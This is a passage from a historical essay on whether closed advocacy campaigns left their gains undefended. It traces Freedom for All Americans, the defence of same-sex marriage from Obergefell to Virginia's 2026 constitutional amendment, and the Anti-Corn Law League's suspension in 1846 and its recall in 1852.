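Freedom for All Americans, a successor to Freedom to Marry, began early in 2015, a few months before the Obergefell ruling, and drew on Freedom to Marry's staff, office and methods. Its goal was a federal law against discrimination. Its spokesman said in VICE News' *After Marriage Equality, Here's What's Next for the LGBT Rights Movement* (2015) that the group intended to win protections state by state until Congress acted. The National Equality Action Team, a volunteer network whose members had made more than 100,000 calls and other contacts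 in 15 marriage campaigns, joined it in February 2016, according to GaySonoma's *National Equality Action Team Relaunches Under Freedom for All Americans Leadership* (2016).

In 2015, its first year, the group reported about $25 million in funding from backers that included the Gill Foundation and Republican donors such as Paul Singer. Tim Gill, the Gill Foundation's founder, spoke of spending $100 million over ten years.

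In Freedom for All Americans' *Final Report* (2023), its chief executive, Kasey Suffredini, described a shorter plan, a "short-term" mission to use the opening that Hillary Clinton's expected presidency would provide. The 19th, a nonprofit news site, reported that the founders had meant the campaign to last only a few months. That can't be right if the plan depended on Clinton, who could not have signed a law before January 2017. Gill's ten-year figure also fits badly with a short campaign, and in 2015 the group's spokesman would not guess how long it would take. The founders may have planned around one presidency while their largest backer planned for longer, but the only detailed account is Suffredini's, which dates from the end of the campaign.

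After Trump's victory the boards voted to continue through the next presidential election and to work in the states meanwhile. The group then took part in several successes:

- Massachusetts banned discrimination against transgender people in public places in 2016. When opponents forced a referendum in 2018, 68 percent of voters kept the law.
- New Hampshire passed transgender protections in 2018 under a Republican legislature and governor, the first state under Republican control to do so.
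- New York passed its transgender rights law in 2019.
- Virginia became the first Southern state with a comprehensive law, in 2020.
- Voters in Anchorage, Alaska, kept their city's transgender protections in 2018.

The group founded or led the campaigns in Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Virginia, and joined a coalition in New York. By its count, 21 states had comprehensive laws by the end, a 25 percent increase. It also claimed four ballot wins, but two of those, in Washington State and Jacksonville, Florida, involved repeal measures that never reached the ballot. The group also gathered supporting briefs, including one from nearly 200 businesses, for Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that the existing federal ban on sex discrimination at work protects LGBT employees.

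Joe Biden's election and a narrow Democratic majority gave the group an opening in 2021. The House passed the Equality Act, as it had in 2019, and the Senate held its first hearing on the bill. Because of the filibuster, the bill needed at least ten Republican votes in the Senate. The group doubled its campaign team and spent 18 months trying to find those votes, running separate campaigns in 11 states, each aimed at particular senators. After the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in June 2022, Congress turned to protecting marriage. The group helped pass the Respect for Marriage Act that year, but the session ended before the Senate could return to legislation against discrimination.

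The group published its final report in January 2023 and closed. It declined several interview requests from The 19th, so little is known beyond its own explanation that the campaign ended with that Congress. In 2021 its two legal entities had reported revenue of $2.8 million and $6.2 million, which does not suggest the group was near insolvency. Haas, one of its two largest institutional donors along with the Gill Foundation, was leaving. That may have influenced the boards, but neither the final report nor The 19th links it to the closure. The closure was orderly, and the group said it would pass on its remaining money, but it was not a planned wind-down as defined earlier because the group had not reached its goal.

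### What moved to the new goal

The skills for running state campaigns clearly carried over to the new group. The wins in Massachusetts and New Hampshire drew on practices that the marriage campaign had refined, such as recruiting Republicans and businesses and collecting personal stories. Large donors moved too, including Haas and Gill. But not all the staff stayed. The final report's list of 23 staff does not include Cameron Tolle, who had run Freedom to Marry's digital team, or Matt McTighe, who led the new group in its first years.

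The Equality Act failed in Congress despite nondiscrimination laws having more public support than same-sex marriage had when it won. The group reported 83 percent support for such laws in 2022, up 11 points since its launch, which implies about 72 percent in 2015, when 63 percent supported same-sex marriage. The marriage campaign won with less support because its last step was a court ruling, which needed five justices, while the Equality Act needed 60 senators. The new campaign's side also won where a court could decide, as in Bostock.

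The marriage campaign's most expensive finding was also hard to reuse. Members of the Civil Marriage Collaborative wrote in Nonprofit Quarterly that, according to research, voters responded badly to talk of rights and benefits but well to talk of love and commitment, especially from a gay person's parents or grandparents. A campaign against discrimination had to ask for rights. It also had to persuade people that a problem existed, since many did not know about the gap in federal law. The marriage campaign had not needed to explain that same-sex couples could not marry.

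From 2020, state legislatures passed a wave of bills, most aimed at transgender young people, so the group was on the defensive in some states while it sought gains in Congress.

Critics drew opposite lessons. Kellan Baker, a health policy expert and longtime advocate, told The 19th that many people had missed a chance in 2015 and 2016 to commit to a longer fight because they wanted to believe it was over. *How the Gay Rights Movement Radicalized and Lost Its Way*, a 2025 opinion essay, argued that gay rights groups should have defended their gains and wound down instead of taking on more radical causes. The record of Freedom for All Americans only partly supports each view. It helped win state laws, which a closed organization would not have done. But it had tied its work to one Congress and stopped when that Congress ended. Freedom to Marry outlasted a dozen years of defeats because it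 had committed to a result instead.

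## Who defended same-sex marriage after 2015

The blogger who asked Evan Wolfson in August 2015 to keep Freedom to Marry open expected officials and legislatures to resist the Obergefell ruling, and worried that a later Supreme Court might overturn it. Officials and legislators did resist, and in 2022 one justice called on the Court to reconsider the ruling. In 2025 a former county clerk asked the Court to overturn it. The ruling still stands, and other groups defended it. Whether closing Freedom to Marry left same-sex marriage undefended depends on how quickly those groups acted and what they left undone between attacks.

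### County clerks, 2015

The first resistance came from county clerks, the local officials who issue marriage licenses in much of the country. The best known was Kim Davis, the clerk of Rowan County, Kentucky, who refused on religious grounds to issue licenses after Obergefell. The American Civil Liberties Union of Kentucky sued her on 2 July 2015, six days after the ruling. In August a federal judge ordered her to issue the licenses, and in September he jailed her for five days for refusing. Her deputies began issuing them while she was in jail. By then Lambda Legal and the Human Rights Campaign had spent two months tracking reluctant officials elsewhere and pressing them to comply.

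Freedom to Marry was still open in the summer of 2015, but it had never sued clerks who refused to comply. The legal groups already sued officials year-round, so they needed no new staff or money for these cases. Wolfson was right that nearly all officials would obey. The clerks who refused were a mild test because they could delay couples but not change the law, and any federal judge could order them to comply with the Supreme Court's ruling.

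### The Dobbs ruling, 2022

On 24 June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the decision did not threaten other unstated constitutional rights, because only abortion involves a human life. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result, but in a separate opinion that no other justice joined, he wrote that the Court should reconsider its precedents on substantive due process, and he named Obergefell as one of them. Under that doctrine, the Constitution's guarantee of "due process of law" protects certain basic rights as well as fair procedures. The Obergefell majority had relied on both that doctrine and the guarantee of equal protection.

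The blogger had reason to worry about appointments. Of the five justices who ruled for the couples in 2015, Anthony Kennedy and Ruth Bader Ginsburg were no longer on the Court by the time of Dobbs, and Stephen Breyer was about to retire. Three of the four dissenters, Thomas, Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts, remained. This encourages opponents of the ruling. *Obergefell v. Hodges Should Be Overturned* (2026), an opinion article on the conservative site the Daily Signal, argues that five unelected lawyers redefined marriage without any basis in the Constitution's text, and that a majority of the current justices already see the problem. The second claim is a guess, since the newer justices have never voted on whether to keep the ruling.

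A marriage campaign that had stayed open could have done little about who sat on the Supreme Court, because presidential and Senate elections decided that and a single-issue group has little influence over them. It could have prepared fallback legislation in Congress before the Court changed, but nobody did.

### The Respect for Marriage Act, 2022

Congress passed the fallback, the Respect for Marriage Act, less than six months after Dobbs. The House of Representatives approved it on 19 July 2022, 25 days after the ruling, by 267 votes to 157, with 47 Republicans in favor. In the Senate the bill, like the Equality Act, needed at least ten Republican votes.

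More than 20,000 Human Rights Campaign members, supporters and volunteers called or emailed their senators within five days, according to Fields in the group's own press release, *Human Rights Campaign Mobilizes Membership in Support of Respect for Marriage Act*. They sent over 21,000 emails, and about 8,000 of them made calls, including more than 550 in Texas and 450 in Florida. They made up less than 1 percent of the 3 million members and supporters the group claims, but few organizations could have reached so many people in a week. Freedom to Marry had closed by then and could not have done so, even if its supporter list still existed.

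Centerline Action, a nonprofit, lobbied Senate Republicans directly. It worked with Conservatives Against Discrimination, a coalition that Freedom for All Americans had formed to win Republican support for nondiscrimination laws. In September 2022 they published a letter from more than 400 current and former Republican officials, according to Metro Weekly's *400 Republicans Urge GOP Senators to Back Marriage Equality*. Signers included Massachusetts governor Charlie Baker and former national party chairman Ken Mehlman. The Log Cabin Republicans, a gay conservative group, lobbied individual senators. Mehlman also wrote in support of the bill in the Wall Street Journal with Ted Olson, the lawyer whom the American Foundation for Equal Rights had recruited for its California case. Olson was the best-known conservative associated with the foundation, which had closed seven years earlier.

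Some Republicans called the bill an election-year stunt. A spokeswoman for Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin called it "unnecessary" because the Court was unlikely to overturn Obergefell. Five senators, including Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Tammy Baldwin, added language to reassure colleagues worried about religious liberty. The Senate passed the amended bill on 29 November by 61 votes to 36, with 12 Republicans in favor. The House passed it on 8 December by 258 to 169, with support from 39 Republicans, and President Biden signed it on 13 December.

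The Act protects less than Obergefell does:

- It repeals the Defense of Marriage Act, which the Court's rulings of 2013 and 2015 had already made unenforceable.
- The federal government must recognize any marriage that was valid in the state where the couple married.
- Each state must honor marriages from other states, whatever the sex or race of the spouses.
- Religious nonprofits may decline to provide services for a wedding.
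- No state has to issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples.

If the Court overturned Obergefell, states could again decide who may marry within their borders, and old bans could come back into force. A couple in a state with a ban would have to marry somewhere else and return home. The Act requires a state to recognize marriages from other states, but not those performed within it. A couple who had married at home before the reversal would therefore depend on their own state's law and courts for recognition there, though the federal government would still recognize their marriage. Congress could also repeal the Act with an ordinary bill. Laws are most at risk in their first ten years, and the Act is still in that period, although the votes it received from both parties make repeal less likely.

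The campaign for the Act is good evidence that the movement could still mobilize without Freedom to Marry, but it also depended on some luck. Freedom for All Americans, a successor organization, was already courting Republican senators for a related bill, the Equality Act, so its coalition and contacts were ready when marriage suddenly became urgent. The organization closed within weeks of the signing.

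### Resolutions in the states and an appeal to the Court

In 2025 legislators in at least nine states introduced measures meant to weaken same-sex couples' right to marry, including five resolutions asking the Supreme Court to overturn Obergefell, according to The Advocate's *Iconic marriage equality activist Evan Wolfson on the future of marriage equality* (2025). Idaho's House of Representatives passed one such resolution. An Oklahoma senator proposed a tax credit for married couples who are the biological parents of a child. The Southern Baptist Convention, the governing body of a large Protestant denomination, voted overwhelmingly that year in favor of reversing the ruling and banning same-sex marriage.

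The effort then spread. An Associated Press analysis, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026), found proposals to ban same-sex marriage in at least 11 states during their current or most recent legislative sessions. Most did not advance. The Tennessee House passed a more practical measure that would let private citizens and organizations refuse to recognize same-sex marriages.

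These legislators were not following public opinion in their states. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States*, based on a large 2025 survey, found that only Mississippi, at 47 percent, and Arkansas, at 50 percent, lacked majority support for same-sex marriage. The resolutions have no legal force, cannot bring a case before the Court, and do little harm to married couples. They do let opponents gather allies and keep the question open while they wait for a suitable case. Many of the resolutions stalled, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to lobbying by defenders.

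In 2025, ten years after she refused to issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples, Kim Davis asked the Supreme Court to overturn Obergefell. She also asked it to cancel the $100,000 in damages that a jury had ordered her to pay David Ermold and David Moore, one of the couples she turned away. The Court had rejected an earlier appeal from her in 2020, when Thomas and Alito criticized Obergefell as a threat to religious liberty. It rejected the new one without comment on 10 November 2025. The couple's lawyers, who included a constitutional litigation institute at Georgetown University, had been on the case for years and did not need a campaign to defend against her appeal.

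Four of the nine justices must agree before the Court will hear an appeal, so fewer than four agreed to hear Davis's. The refusal does not show how many would vote to keep Obergefell. A justice who hoped to overturn it might well have preferred another case, because Davis's appeal also involved whether a public official's religious beliefs could excuse her from damages.

### A national campaign against the ruling, 2026

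In 2026 the Greater Than campaign, a coalition of 47 conservative organizations, was pressing the Supreme Court to reverse Obergefell. Some of its backers spent decades working to overturn Roe, The Advocate reported. One of the campaign's main architects is Katy Faust, who runs a Seattle nonprofit called Them Before Us. Her strategy is to stop arguing about the rights of adults and to present children as "the real victims" of same-sex marriage.

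Jim Obergefell, the widower whose lawsuit gave the ruling its name, answered in the same article that same-sex couples are far more likely than others to foster and adopt children, and that decades of research show their children do as well as other couples' children. The Advocate's *Marriage equality turns 11 as conservatives renew their attacks* (2026) quotes a June 2026 statement by Kelley Robinson, president of the Human Rights Campaign, warning of a "coordinated, well-funded campaign to roll back our rights". Her organization has to answer that campaign while also fighting laws aimed at transgender people, which she mentioned in the same sentence.

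The closure probably hurts the movement more in this episode than in the earlier ones. Freedom to Marry specialized in coordinating dozens of groups around one tested message, and the Greater Than campaign now does this for the other side. Freedom to Marry's research is still public, but its main advice was to talk about the couple's love and commitment. To answer an argument about children, campaigners would have to do new work, or at least find the people who answered it before 2015, since nobody kept them together.

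### Virginia removes its ban, 2026

Obergefell made state bans on same-sex marriage unenforceable but did not remove them from state law. In 2006, about 57 percent of Virginia voters had approved the Marshall-Newman Amendment, which added a ban to the state constitution. A federal court struck it down in 2014, and same-sex couples began marrying there that year, but the text stayed in the constitution. Republican lawmakers refused for years to let a repeal out of committee, and many hoped that the state might one day enforce the ban again. In 2024 the Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, signed a law meant to keep same-sex marriage legal in Virginia whatever the federal courts decided. But a state constitution takes precedence over state law, so the ban would probably override the new law if it came back into force.

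To amend Virginia's constitution, both chambers of the legislature must approve identical wording before and after a House of Delegates election, and then the voters decide. The legislature approved the repeal of the same-sex marriage ban in 2025 and 2026, with slim Republican support (Moore, 2026, *All three amendments Ok'd*). The amendment also affirms that two adults may marry regardless of sex, gender or race.

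A new coalition, Virginians for Marriage Equality, began its public campaign at the start of June 2026, five months before the vote. Mountain Media News reported from the launch that the coalition's leaders included state legislator Kirk McPike and the director of Equality Virginia, the state's gay rights group. The director of the American Civil Liberties Union of Virginia also spoke. Most of the leaders and speakers were local people with long experience of the issue. One speaker, Adam Ebbin, had argued and voted against the ban as a legislator twenty years earlier.

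On 3 November 2026, Virginia voters approved an amendment protecting same-sex marriage in the state constitution. Election-night reports put the yes vote at 56 or 57 percent. In *Virginia's three amendments drew mixed results in 21 cities, counties*, Guerra gave a later count of 57.9 percent, based on unofficial state returns. The State Board of Elections was due to certify the result on 7 December, so none of these figures is final. In Charlottesville, 87 percent of voters supported the amendment, while 85 percent in rural Buchanan County opposed it. Virginia is the first Southern state to protect same-sex marriage in its constitution, and the amendment is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

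A lawsuit may still undo the amendment. Ben Purves, the pastor of a church in Prince William County, sued before the vote on it with help from the Founding Freedoms Law Center, the legal arm of a conservative group called the Family Foundation. He argues that clerks failed to post copies of the amendment at courthouses at least three months before the 2025 election, as state law then required, according to Metro Weekly's *Virginia Pastor Sues to Block Repeal of Same-Sex Marriage Ban* (2026). He wants the county's circuit court to invalidate the amendment regardless of the result. After the vote, Metro Weekly expected a ruling within weeks.

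The complaint has some force, though it sounds like a technicality. The same law center has challenged Virginia's new abortion rights amendment over the same posting rule. In that case the state conceded that clerks had not met the requirement anywhere in Virginia, according to Potomac Local's *Judge Allows Challenge to Virginia's Abortion Rights Amendment to Proceed* (2026). On 4 December 2026 Judge Jack Hurley refused to stop the state from certifying the abortion vote but let the lawsuit continue. The state mainly argues that the legislature has since repealed the posting rule retroactively. Woods reports in *Judge to decide Dec. 4 if Virginia's reproductive rights constitutional amendment will stand* that another court dismissed a similar suit over the summer and that the group behind it is seeking an appeal. But the same issue came up in a successful effort to strike down a redistricting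 measure that voters had approved in the spring.

If the marriage amendment were struck down, its supporters would probably need a new vote in the legislature, an election in 2027 and a second legislative vote before they could return to the ballot in 2028. The campaign still had work to do after winning a referendum. In the abortion case, the advocacy coalition behind the amendment joined the state as a co-defendant, which it could not have done if it had dissolved on election night.

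Nevada voters had already removed their state's ban in 2020, and voters in California, Colorado and Hawaii did the same in 2024. Hawaii's vote repealed the 1998 amendment that had undone Wolfson's first court victory. Around thirty states still have a ban in their constitution or statutes, and those bans could take effect again if the Court overturned Obergefell.

### Public support since 2015

Support for same-sex marriage kept rising for several years after Freedom to Marry closed and then began to fall. Gallup polls found 60 percent support in May 2015, slightly lower than the 63 percent Wolfson usually quotes for that year. Support reached 71 percent in 2022. The table shows the share of adults in Gallup's polls who think same-sex marriages should be legally valid.

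| Year | All adults | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | 16% |
| 2022 | 71% | 55% |
| 2023 | 71% | 49% |
| 2025 | 68% | 41% |
| 2026 | 65% | 37% |

Republican support for same-sex marriage fell by 18 points in four years. Democratic support hardly moved and stood at 87 percent in 2026, according to *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026). The Associated Press described independents as largely stable, but their support was 67 percent in 2026, down from 76 percent a year earlier (Gallup, 2025). That nine-point drop may be partly noise, since each party group is a small part of the sample. If the next poll confirms it, the decline is no longer limited to Republicans.

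*A key civil right is losing support* (Daily Kos, 2025) blames the decline on Republican leaders, arguing that from about 2022 they attacked gay people and their allies as "groomers" and then campaigned heavily against transgender rights. Daily Kos is a partisan Democratic site, and the article's main evidence is that these campaigns coincided with the decline. The timing does fit, since Republican support for same-sex marriage peaked in 2021 and 2022 and dropped six points by 2023.

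The end of the marriage movement's persuasion work is harder to blame for the later fall in Republican support. Freedom to Marry stopped its public work in early 2016, and the Civil Marriage Collaborative shut down the same year, yet Republican support rose from 47 percent in 2017 to 55 percent in 2021. If that support had depended on the campaign's advertising, it should have fallen sooner. It is more plausible that support may hold without a campaign while opponents are quiet, and then fall when they return to the subject and nobody answers them. Freedom to Marry had built its methods for that kind of contest. Testing this explanation would require data on which messages Republican voters heard after 2022, and from whom, which Gallup's annual question does not collect.

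The movement has not yet lost a vote because of the decline in national support. Virginia's repeal of its same-sex marriage ban passed in the year when support slipped to 65 percent, with a majority about as large as the one that had voted for the ban.

### Wolfson's later view of the risk

In 2017, soon after Donald Trump took office, Wolfson said he was "not really worried they're going to take away the freedom to marry", citing public opinion, the more than a million gay people who had married, and the more than a hundred court rulings that came before the final one. He also warned against complacency. Asked in the Washington Blade's *Evan Wolfson on the 10-year legacy of marriage equality* (2025) whether he still agreed, he said, "So far, I stand by everything I said." He thought other communities, including transgender people and immigrants, were in more immediate danger.

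He told The Advocate the same month that two justices probably opposed the ruling and that a majority for overturning it was unlikely, though "anything can happen". He dismissed the state resolutions as "stunts". He described the Respect for Marriage Act as "a sort of a 90 percent safeguard" if the ruling were overturned, because couples could marry in one state and keep their recognition in the others. The gap in protection would affect couples who cannot easily travel and those who live where officials would look for reasons not to recognize them.

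His forecast about the Court has held so far, but two of his other statements in 2025 have proved less accurate. He told the Blade that public support "hasn't gone backward", which was true compared with 2015 but not with 2022. By 2025, Republican support had also fallen below the 47 percent he had cited with satisfaction in 2017. He also said that opponents had "moved on to other battles", but by the following year 47 organizations were campaigning together to reverse the ruling.

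Neither interview covers whether Freedom to Marry should have stayed open. Wolfson tells people who worry about marriage to get to work, and he treats that as a job for everyone rather than for a particular organization. He has kept giving interviews and public advice, much as he said in 2016 that he would. Obergefell is more worried. "We should not feel safe in any of the rights we enjoy," he told The Advocate in 2026. He reasons that for almost fifty years Americans trusted precedent to protect abortion rights, and they were wrong.

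### How far the charge holds

The American Civil Liberties Union of Kentucky went to court to defend same-sex marriage within a week of Obergefell. Supporters in Congress passed a bill through the House within a month of Dobbs, and the Human Rights Campaign could mobilize thousands of callers to support it within days. Local leaders ran and won the Virginia campaign. Married couples also help protect the right. About 823,000 same-sex couples are now married, more than twice as many as in 2015, and they are raising nearly 300,000 children. Patashnik found this kind of stake in lasting reforms. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, a conservative appointed after Obergefell, has signaled that she understands how much people have built around the right to marry, which gives Jim Obergefell, the lead plaintiff, "a little bit of hope".

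Critics of the closure can point out that most of this defense was a reaction to a threat. For seven years after the ruling, couples had no federal statute to fall back on, and Congress passed one only after the Court had shown it would overturn a famous precedent. Most states with dormant bans kept them. A national organization devoted only to marriage might have spent the quiet years, when Republican support was still rising, getting those bans repealed.

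The delay in Congress is the weaker complaint. Republicans controlled the Senate from 2015 until early 2021, and even after Dobbs some senators called the bill unnecessary, an argument that would have been much easier to make in 2017. The complaint about state bans is more serious. Changing them takes several years of lobbying legislators and then a ballot campaign, and Freedom to Marry was unusually good at both. Nevada repealed its ban in 2020, before the Dobbs scare. Even so, a campaign could not have forced a hostile Virginia committee to hold a vote, and opponents control the legislature in many of the states that still have bans.

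Freedom to Marry was one group in a large movement. When it closed, the Human Rights Campaign, the legal groups that had brought the marriage cases, and state organizations such as Equality Virginia stayed open, with their own members, lawyers and donors. Their record since 2015 is evidence about closing a single-issue group while groups with broader work remain. It cannot show that a gain would survive if the only organization behind it closed, or if every group in the movement closed at once. It also comes from an issue where hundreds of thousands of married couples would immediately notice a reversal.

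It is also unclear whether the defense would have been strong enough against a Court determined to overturn Obergefell. No other justice signed Thomas's call to reconsider the ruling, and fewer than four wanted to hear Davis's appeal. If five justices decided to overturn it, lobbying would not stop them, and the Respect for Marriage Act and the new state amendments would have to limit the damage. Some of the capacity that produced the Act is already gone, since Freedom for All Americans has closed and the Haas Fund has finished its last grants. The Greater Than campaign therefore faces fewer defenders than there were in 2022, when the Act passed.

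## The Anti-Corn Law League: suspended in 1846, recalled in 1852

Unlike Freedom to Marry, the Anti-Corn Law League, a British campaign for free trade in grain, left a plan for a restart. Its leaders suspended it in 1846 and agreed to recall its Council if anyone tried to revive the laws they had defeated. Six years later a hostile government took office, and the League's old members met within two days.

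### How the League won

The Corn Laws kept foreign grain expensive or shut it out, which protected the income of British landowners and farmers and raised the price of bread. The law of 1815 banned imports of wheat until the domestic price reached 80 shillings a quarter, a measure of eight bushels. By 1828 Parliament had replaced the ban with duties that fell as the price rose. Opponents in Manchester formed an association in 1838, which grew into the national League. Richard Cobden, a calico manufacturer, directed its strategy, and John Bright was its most famous speaker. The League sent lecturers around the country, worked on the voting registers, held large fund-raising bazaars, and raised £50,000 and then £100,000 from supporters. In the autumn of 1845 the English harvest was poor and disease struck the Irish potato crop. Sir Robert Peel, the Conservative prime minister, proposed repeal,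 and his bill became law on 26 June 1846. Protectionists in his own party helped defeat him on another bill the same night, and he resigned, crediting Cobden with repeal.

Historians have disagreed about how much credit the League deserved for repeal. In *The People's Bread*, Pickering and Tyrrell (2000) note that Norman McCord, whose 1958 history was still the leading account, thought members of Parliament had settled repeal in the House of Commons and the League had little influence on the decision. Pickering and Tyrrell consider the League more important to British political life as a whole.

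### The closing meeting

The League's leaders met in Manchester Town Hall on 2 July 1846, less than a week after repeal became law. Cobden moved that they "suspend the active operations" of the League and that its executive council close its affairs as quickly as possible. Mongredien's *History of the Free-Trade Movement in England*, an 1881 book that defends free trade and admires the League, quotes the resolution, which does not mention a recall in that version. Two days after the meeting, the Spectator, a London weekly, reported that it had suspended the Council and would bring it back at "any attempt to revive the Corn-laws". Archibald Prentice, a member of the executive council who later wrote the League's history, described the League as "conditionally dissolved".

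The leaders had therefore included a recall clause when they suspended the League. The Spectator thought there was "just the shadow of a chance" that anyone would need it. The League's chairman, George Wilson, said in 1852 that the Council had stopped work believing that nobody would ever call on it again.

Late in 1845, when repeal was still in doubt, the League proposed a £250,000 fund, and supporters pledged money to it. The meeting collected a first instalment of 20 percent and released subscribers from the rest. If they had pledged the full amount, the League collected about £50,000 and gave up £200,000, which matches the sum that Mongredien praises its leaders for giving up. The leaders do not seem to have kept a reserve for a recall, since they had to open a new subscription in 1852.

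However, the League rewarded its own leaders generously. The meeting voted Wilson £10,000. Journal of Liberal History's *The Anti-Corn Law League is wound up* adds that Cobden received £75,000, in recognition of the financial burden he had carried, and Bright £5,000 for a library. Each member of the Council got a silver tea and coffee service.

The paid staff did less well. John Roebuck, a member of Parliament who disliked the League, had predicted that repeal would disband "an army of noisy people". Edward Watkin, a League supporter, later recalled that many could not find work because they had been agitators. Some lecturers settled into new careers. Timothy Falvey edited a Hampshire newspaper for twenty-one years, and John Murray became a railway stationmaster. James Acland got a job at a telegraph company with Wilson's help but lost it after using the messages he saw to gamble on the stock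 market. Unlike Freedom to Marry's managers, the League's leaders seem to have helped their staff only occasionally.

### A gain that had not yet arrived

The League suspended its work more than two years before its victory took full effect. Peel's act kept a moderate duty on imported grain until February 1849 and only a small registration charge after that. A new government could have stopped the reduction with an ordinary bill before farmers, merchants and consumers had any experience of free trade in grain.

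That did not happen, largely because of the famine in Ireland. In January 1847 Lord John Russell, Peel's successor, asked Parliament to suspend the remaining corn duties until September so that food could come in faster. A leading Protectionist seconded the motion, though he pointed out that suspending a duty was not the same as abolishing it. By 1849 the Protectionists were making their last stand over the Navigation Laws, which reserved much of Britain's trade for British ships. They lost that fight too, while the League was still suspended.

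Nobody had appointed a caretaker body, but three of the League's leaders did much of the work of one. Cobden and Bright sat in Parliament throughout these years, where they could hardly miss an attempt to bring back the duties. Wilson stayed at his post in Newall's Buildings in Manchester and chaired a series of other political organizations. Pickering and Tyrrell describe him as ready to call on the League's supporters.

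### The recall

On 23 February 1852 the Earl of Derby became prime minister after Russell's government fell. Derby was the only member of Peel's cabinet to leave over repeal, and he now led the Protectionists. He had no majority in the House of Commons.

Old members of the League met in Manchester two days later, apparently at six hours' notice, according to The Leader, a London weekly. Wilson called them together with the help of a local association for financial and parliamentary reform. They adjourned until 2 March to hear Derby explain his policy, but authorized the executive to reassemble the Council sooner. By the end of the week, the League's leaders sent a circular to all former Council members declaring "the struggle is now inevitable".

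Strictly, the condition for recalling the League had not been met, because Derby had not yet tried to restore the duties. The Council decided that a government pledged to restore them was reason enough. If it had waited for a bill, it would have had to organize while Parliament was debating. The 1846 wording, as The Spectator reported it, allowed this decision, and the people who made it had also agreed the wording.

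Between 400 and 500 people came to Newall's Buildings on 2 March. They passed four resolutions:

- They reconstituted the League under its old rules.
- They asked the Council to contact supporters all over the country and urge them to keep out candidates who favored any duty on foreign grain.
- They asked the Queen to dissolve Parliament at once, so that voters could settle the question.
- They opened a subscription.

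Supporters promised £27,500 in about 25 minutes, according to The Watchman's *Revival of the Anti-Corn-Law League*. More than four-fifths of it came from thirty subscriptions of £500 or £1,000. The League's notice in The Leader shows that most of the large subscribers were firms and businessmen in Manchester and nearby towns. According to the notice, the League would call in no more than 10 percent of any subscription of £10 or more. It therefore began with about £3,000 in cash and the promise of much more, so donors could commit large sums without losing them if the threat passed.

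The League had to settle two disagreements before it could act. One was over whether to use the revived organization for a broader purpose, as some members wanted. Wilson himself had said the week before that he would like to campaign for general reform, including changes to Parliament, as well as free trade. According to The Spectator, Cobden argued that free traders had a majority in the House of Commons on corn but would become a minority if they added other issues, and that a settlement a few months away could then take as many years. The meeting agreed with him. The League could easily have slipped into goal succession, but its promise to return only for the Corn Laws gave Cobden a good reason to refuse.

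Others thought the League should wait, since the Protectionists might abandon their policy once they held office. Cobden replied that he believed the Protectionists were sincere and did not want to give them time to prepare. He also said that merchants, manufacturers and shipowners planned two or three years ahead and could not do so while the question was open. He wanted to force the ministers to renounce protection, resign or call an election. Thomas Bazley, a Manchester ally, told the meeting that Peel, shortly before his death, had advised him on free trade to "take care to keep what you have got".

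The League then returned to its old methods. At its request, Charles Villiers, who had moved for repeal year after year before 1846, gave notice of a motion to test the House of Commons on free trade. Six years after the closure, the League was also able to call back some former speakers, including John Finnigan, who had become involved in Irish and working-class radical politics and had been in trouble with the police in 1848.

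### How the government gave up protection

At the time, members of Parliament who became ministers had to stand for re-election, so Derby's colleagues had to address their voters within days of taking office. The addresses The Spectator printed are mostly evasive. Benjamin Disraeli, the new Chancellor of the Exchequer, promised a policy in keeping with his party's principles "at no distant period" and spoke of relief for interests suffering from "unequal taxation". Sir John Pakington, the colonial secretary, said the government would "bow to the decision of the country". Only Robert Christopher, who held a junior post, said plainly that he had taken office to help reverse the free trade policy. At the League's meeting, Thomas Milner Gibson, one of its allies in Parliament, drew laughter by pointing out that the word "protection" was missing from the addresses.

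When free traders questioned them in Parliament, ministers answered that the government would not propose a return to protection that session, or later unless voters elected a large majority in favor of it. The general election of July 1852 did not produce such a majority. Derby stayed in office until 17 December, though Mongredien writes as if the election itself restored a Liberal government. He resigned after the House of Commons rejected Disraeli's budget, and a coalition of Whigs and Peel's former followers replaced his government.

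The budget did not restore the corn duties, and Cobden wrote to Wilson that it had "finally closed the controversy with Protection" and that Wilson could dissolve the League whenever he liked. The revived League had lasted less than a year. Parliament went on removing duties on other goods, and in 1869 it abolished the last small charge on imported corn.

### How much the recall achieved

The recall worked very well. The Council had undisputed authority, a clear purpose, a chairman already in place, and nearby donors who had profited from free trade. A new group formed in February 1852 would have had to argue about its name, rules and leaders before it raised any money. The League spent a week on only one question, how broad its aims should be.

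It is much less certain that the recall saved free trade. Derby's government was weak from the start. One of his own ministers, Joseph Henley, told his voters that the House of Commons contained "a large majority of Liberal Members", and another speaker at the League's meeting said that Peel's former followers still firmly supported free trade. Derby could not restore the duties without an election, and several ministers had already said that one was coming soon, so the League's petition to the Queen probably had little effect on its date. The League failed to get the immediate election it wanted.

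The ministers also began to retreat before the League had done much. Disraeli dated his careful address 1 March, the day before the League formally revived. The Times' *Anti Corn-Law League*, published on 4 March, ridiculed Manchester for mobilizing against Protectionists who were already "wriggling as fast as they decently can out of their creed". This evidence is not quite conclusive. The old members had first met on 25 February and ministers could have read about it, so some of the caution in their addresses may have been a response to the League's return.

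Voters' experience of cheaper food probably mattered more than either. Cobden told the meeting that Britain had imported the equivalent of 50 million quarters of grain and flour since the League stopped work, more than in the previous thirty-one years, and that this fed five million people. These were a campaigner's figures, and part of the increase was due to the famine. Even so, by 1852 millions of people were eating bread made from imported grain, and manufacturers and merchants had based their plans on the imports.

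The best case for the recall is that Cobden could not know any of this in March 1852. He feared that the Protectionists would fight the election on religion or loyalty to the Crown and then claim a mandate to tax corn. The League's letters and speakers made that harder by keeping corn in front of the voters, though it is impossible to say whether they changed the result in any constituency. This precaution took only a few thousand pounds from supporters at first and a few months of the leaders' time.

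A recall also depends on having people to answer it. When protection became a serious cause in Britain again around 1900, Cobden, Bright and Wilson were all dead. Free traders set up a new body, the Free Trade Union, which borrowed the League's methods and sent out traveling speakers.

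## The American Anti-Slavery Society: the dispute over closing, 1865 to 1870

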